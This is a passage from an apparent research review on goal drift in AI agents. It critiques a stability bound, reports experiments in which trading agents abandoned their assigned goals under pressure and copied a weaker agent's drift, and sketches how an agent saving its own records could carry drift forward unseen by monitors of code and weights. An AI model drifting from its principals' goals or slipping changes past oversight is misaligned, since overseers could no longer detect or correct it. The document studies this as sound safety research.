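The paper also offers a stability argument based on contraction, which assumes that each cycle multiplies the expected drift by a factor L and adds L times the average gain in quality, μ. If L is below 1, drift settles at Lμ/(1 − L), which is 0.01 when L = 0.5 and μ = 0.01. But an earlier result in the paper uses L as a cap on how much drift can change per unit of change in quality. Under that assumption, the bound on drift grows by at least 0.005 per cycle and never levels off. The paper does not derive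 the per-cycle rule from the cap or measure L, so the limit remains an assumption.

### Drift in a model that never changes

SAHOO changes the prompt and the answer but not the model's weights, and the revised answers do not carry over to other tasks. By the standard of Pu and colleagues, the model has not modified itself. The agents in the experiments by Arike and colleagues did not modify themselves by this standard either. Those experiments measured what the agents did rather than how their wording changed.

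In those experiments, each agent managed a simulated stock portfolio. It received a goal in its instructions and then faced pressure from its environment to pursue a competing one. The best performer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with additional scaffolding, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift correlated with the agents' growing tendency to copy patterns from the context as it lengthened.

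Copying would also explain why the agents in *Inherited Goal Drift* often picked up a weaker agent's drift. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted. How well a model prioritized its designers' instructions over others did not reliably predict whether it would drift.

An agent that saves its own records can turn this temporary drift into a lasting change. Suppose a trading agent drifts late in a long session and stores the session as an example of good practice. The next session starts with a short context but inherits the drifted behaviour, even though the model's weights have not changed. A designer who monitored only code and weights would miss this change.

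These studies did not make the comparison needed to separate the two causes. The drift experiments used agents that could not modify themselves, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's benchmarks measured programming skill. Pu and colleagues recommend testing a new improvement procedure against the old one from matched starting points with equal budgets, and the same design would work for goals.

An experimenter could copy an agent before it modifies itself and give both versions the same short and long tasks. Suppose the original acts against its goal in 2% of decisions on short tasks and 10% on long ones, while the modified version does so in 6% and 14%. The modification then adds 4 percentage points at either length, and the long context adds 8. If the modified version instead reached 30% on long tasks, the modification would also have made the agent more vulnerable to long contexts. An experimenter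 who tested only short tasks would miss this effect.
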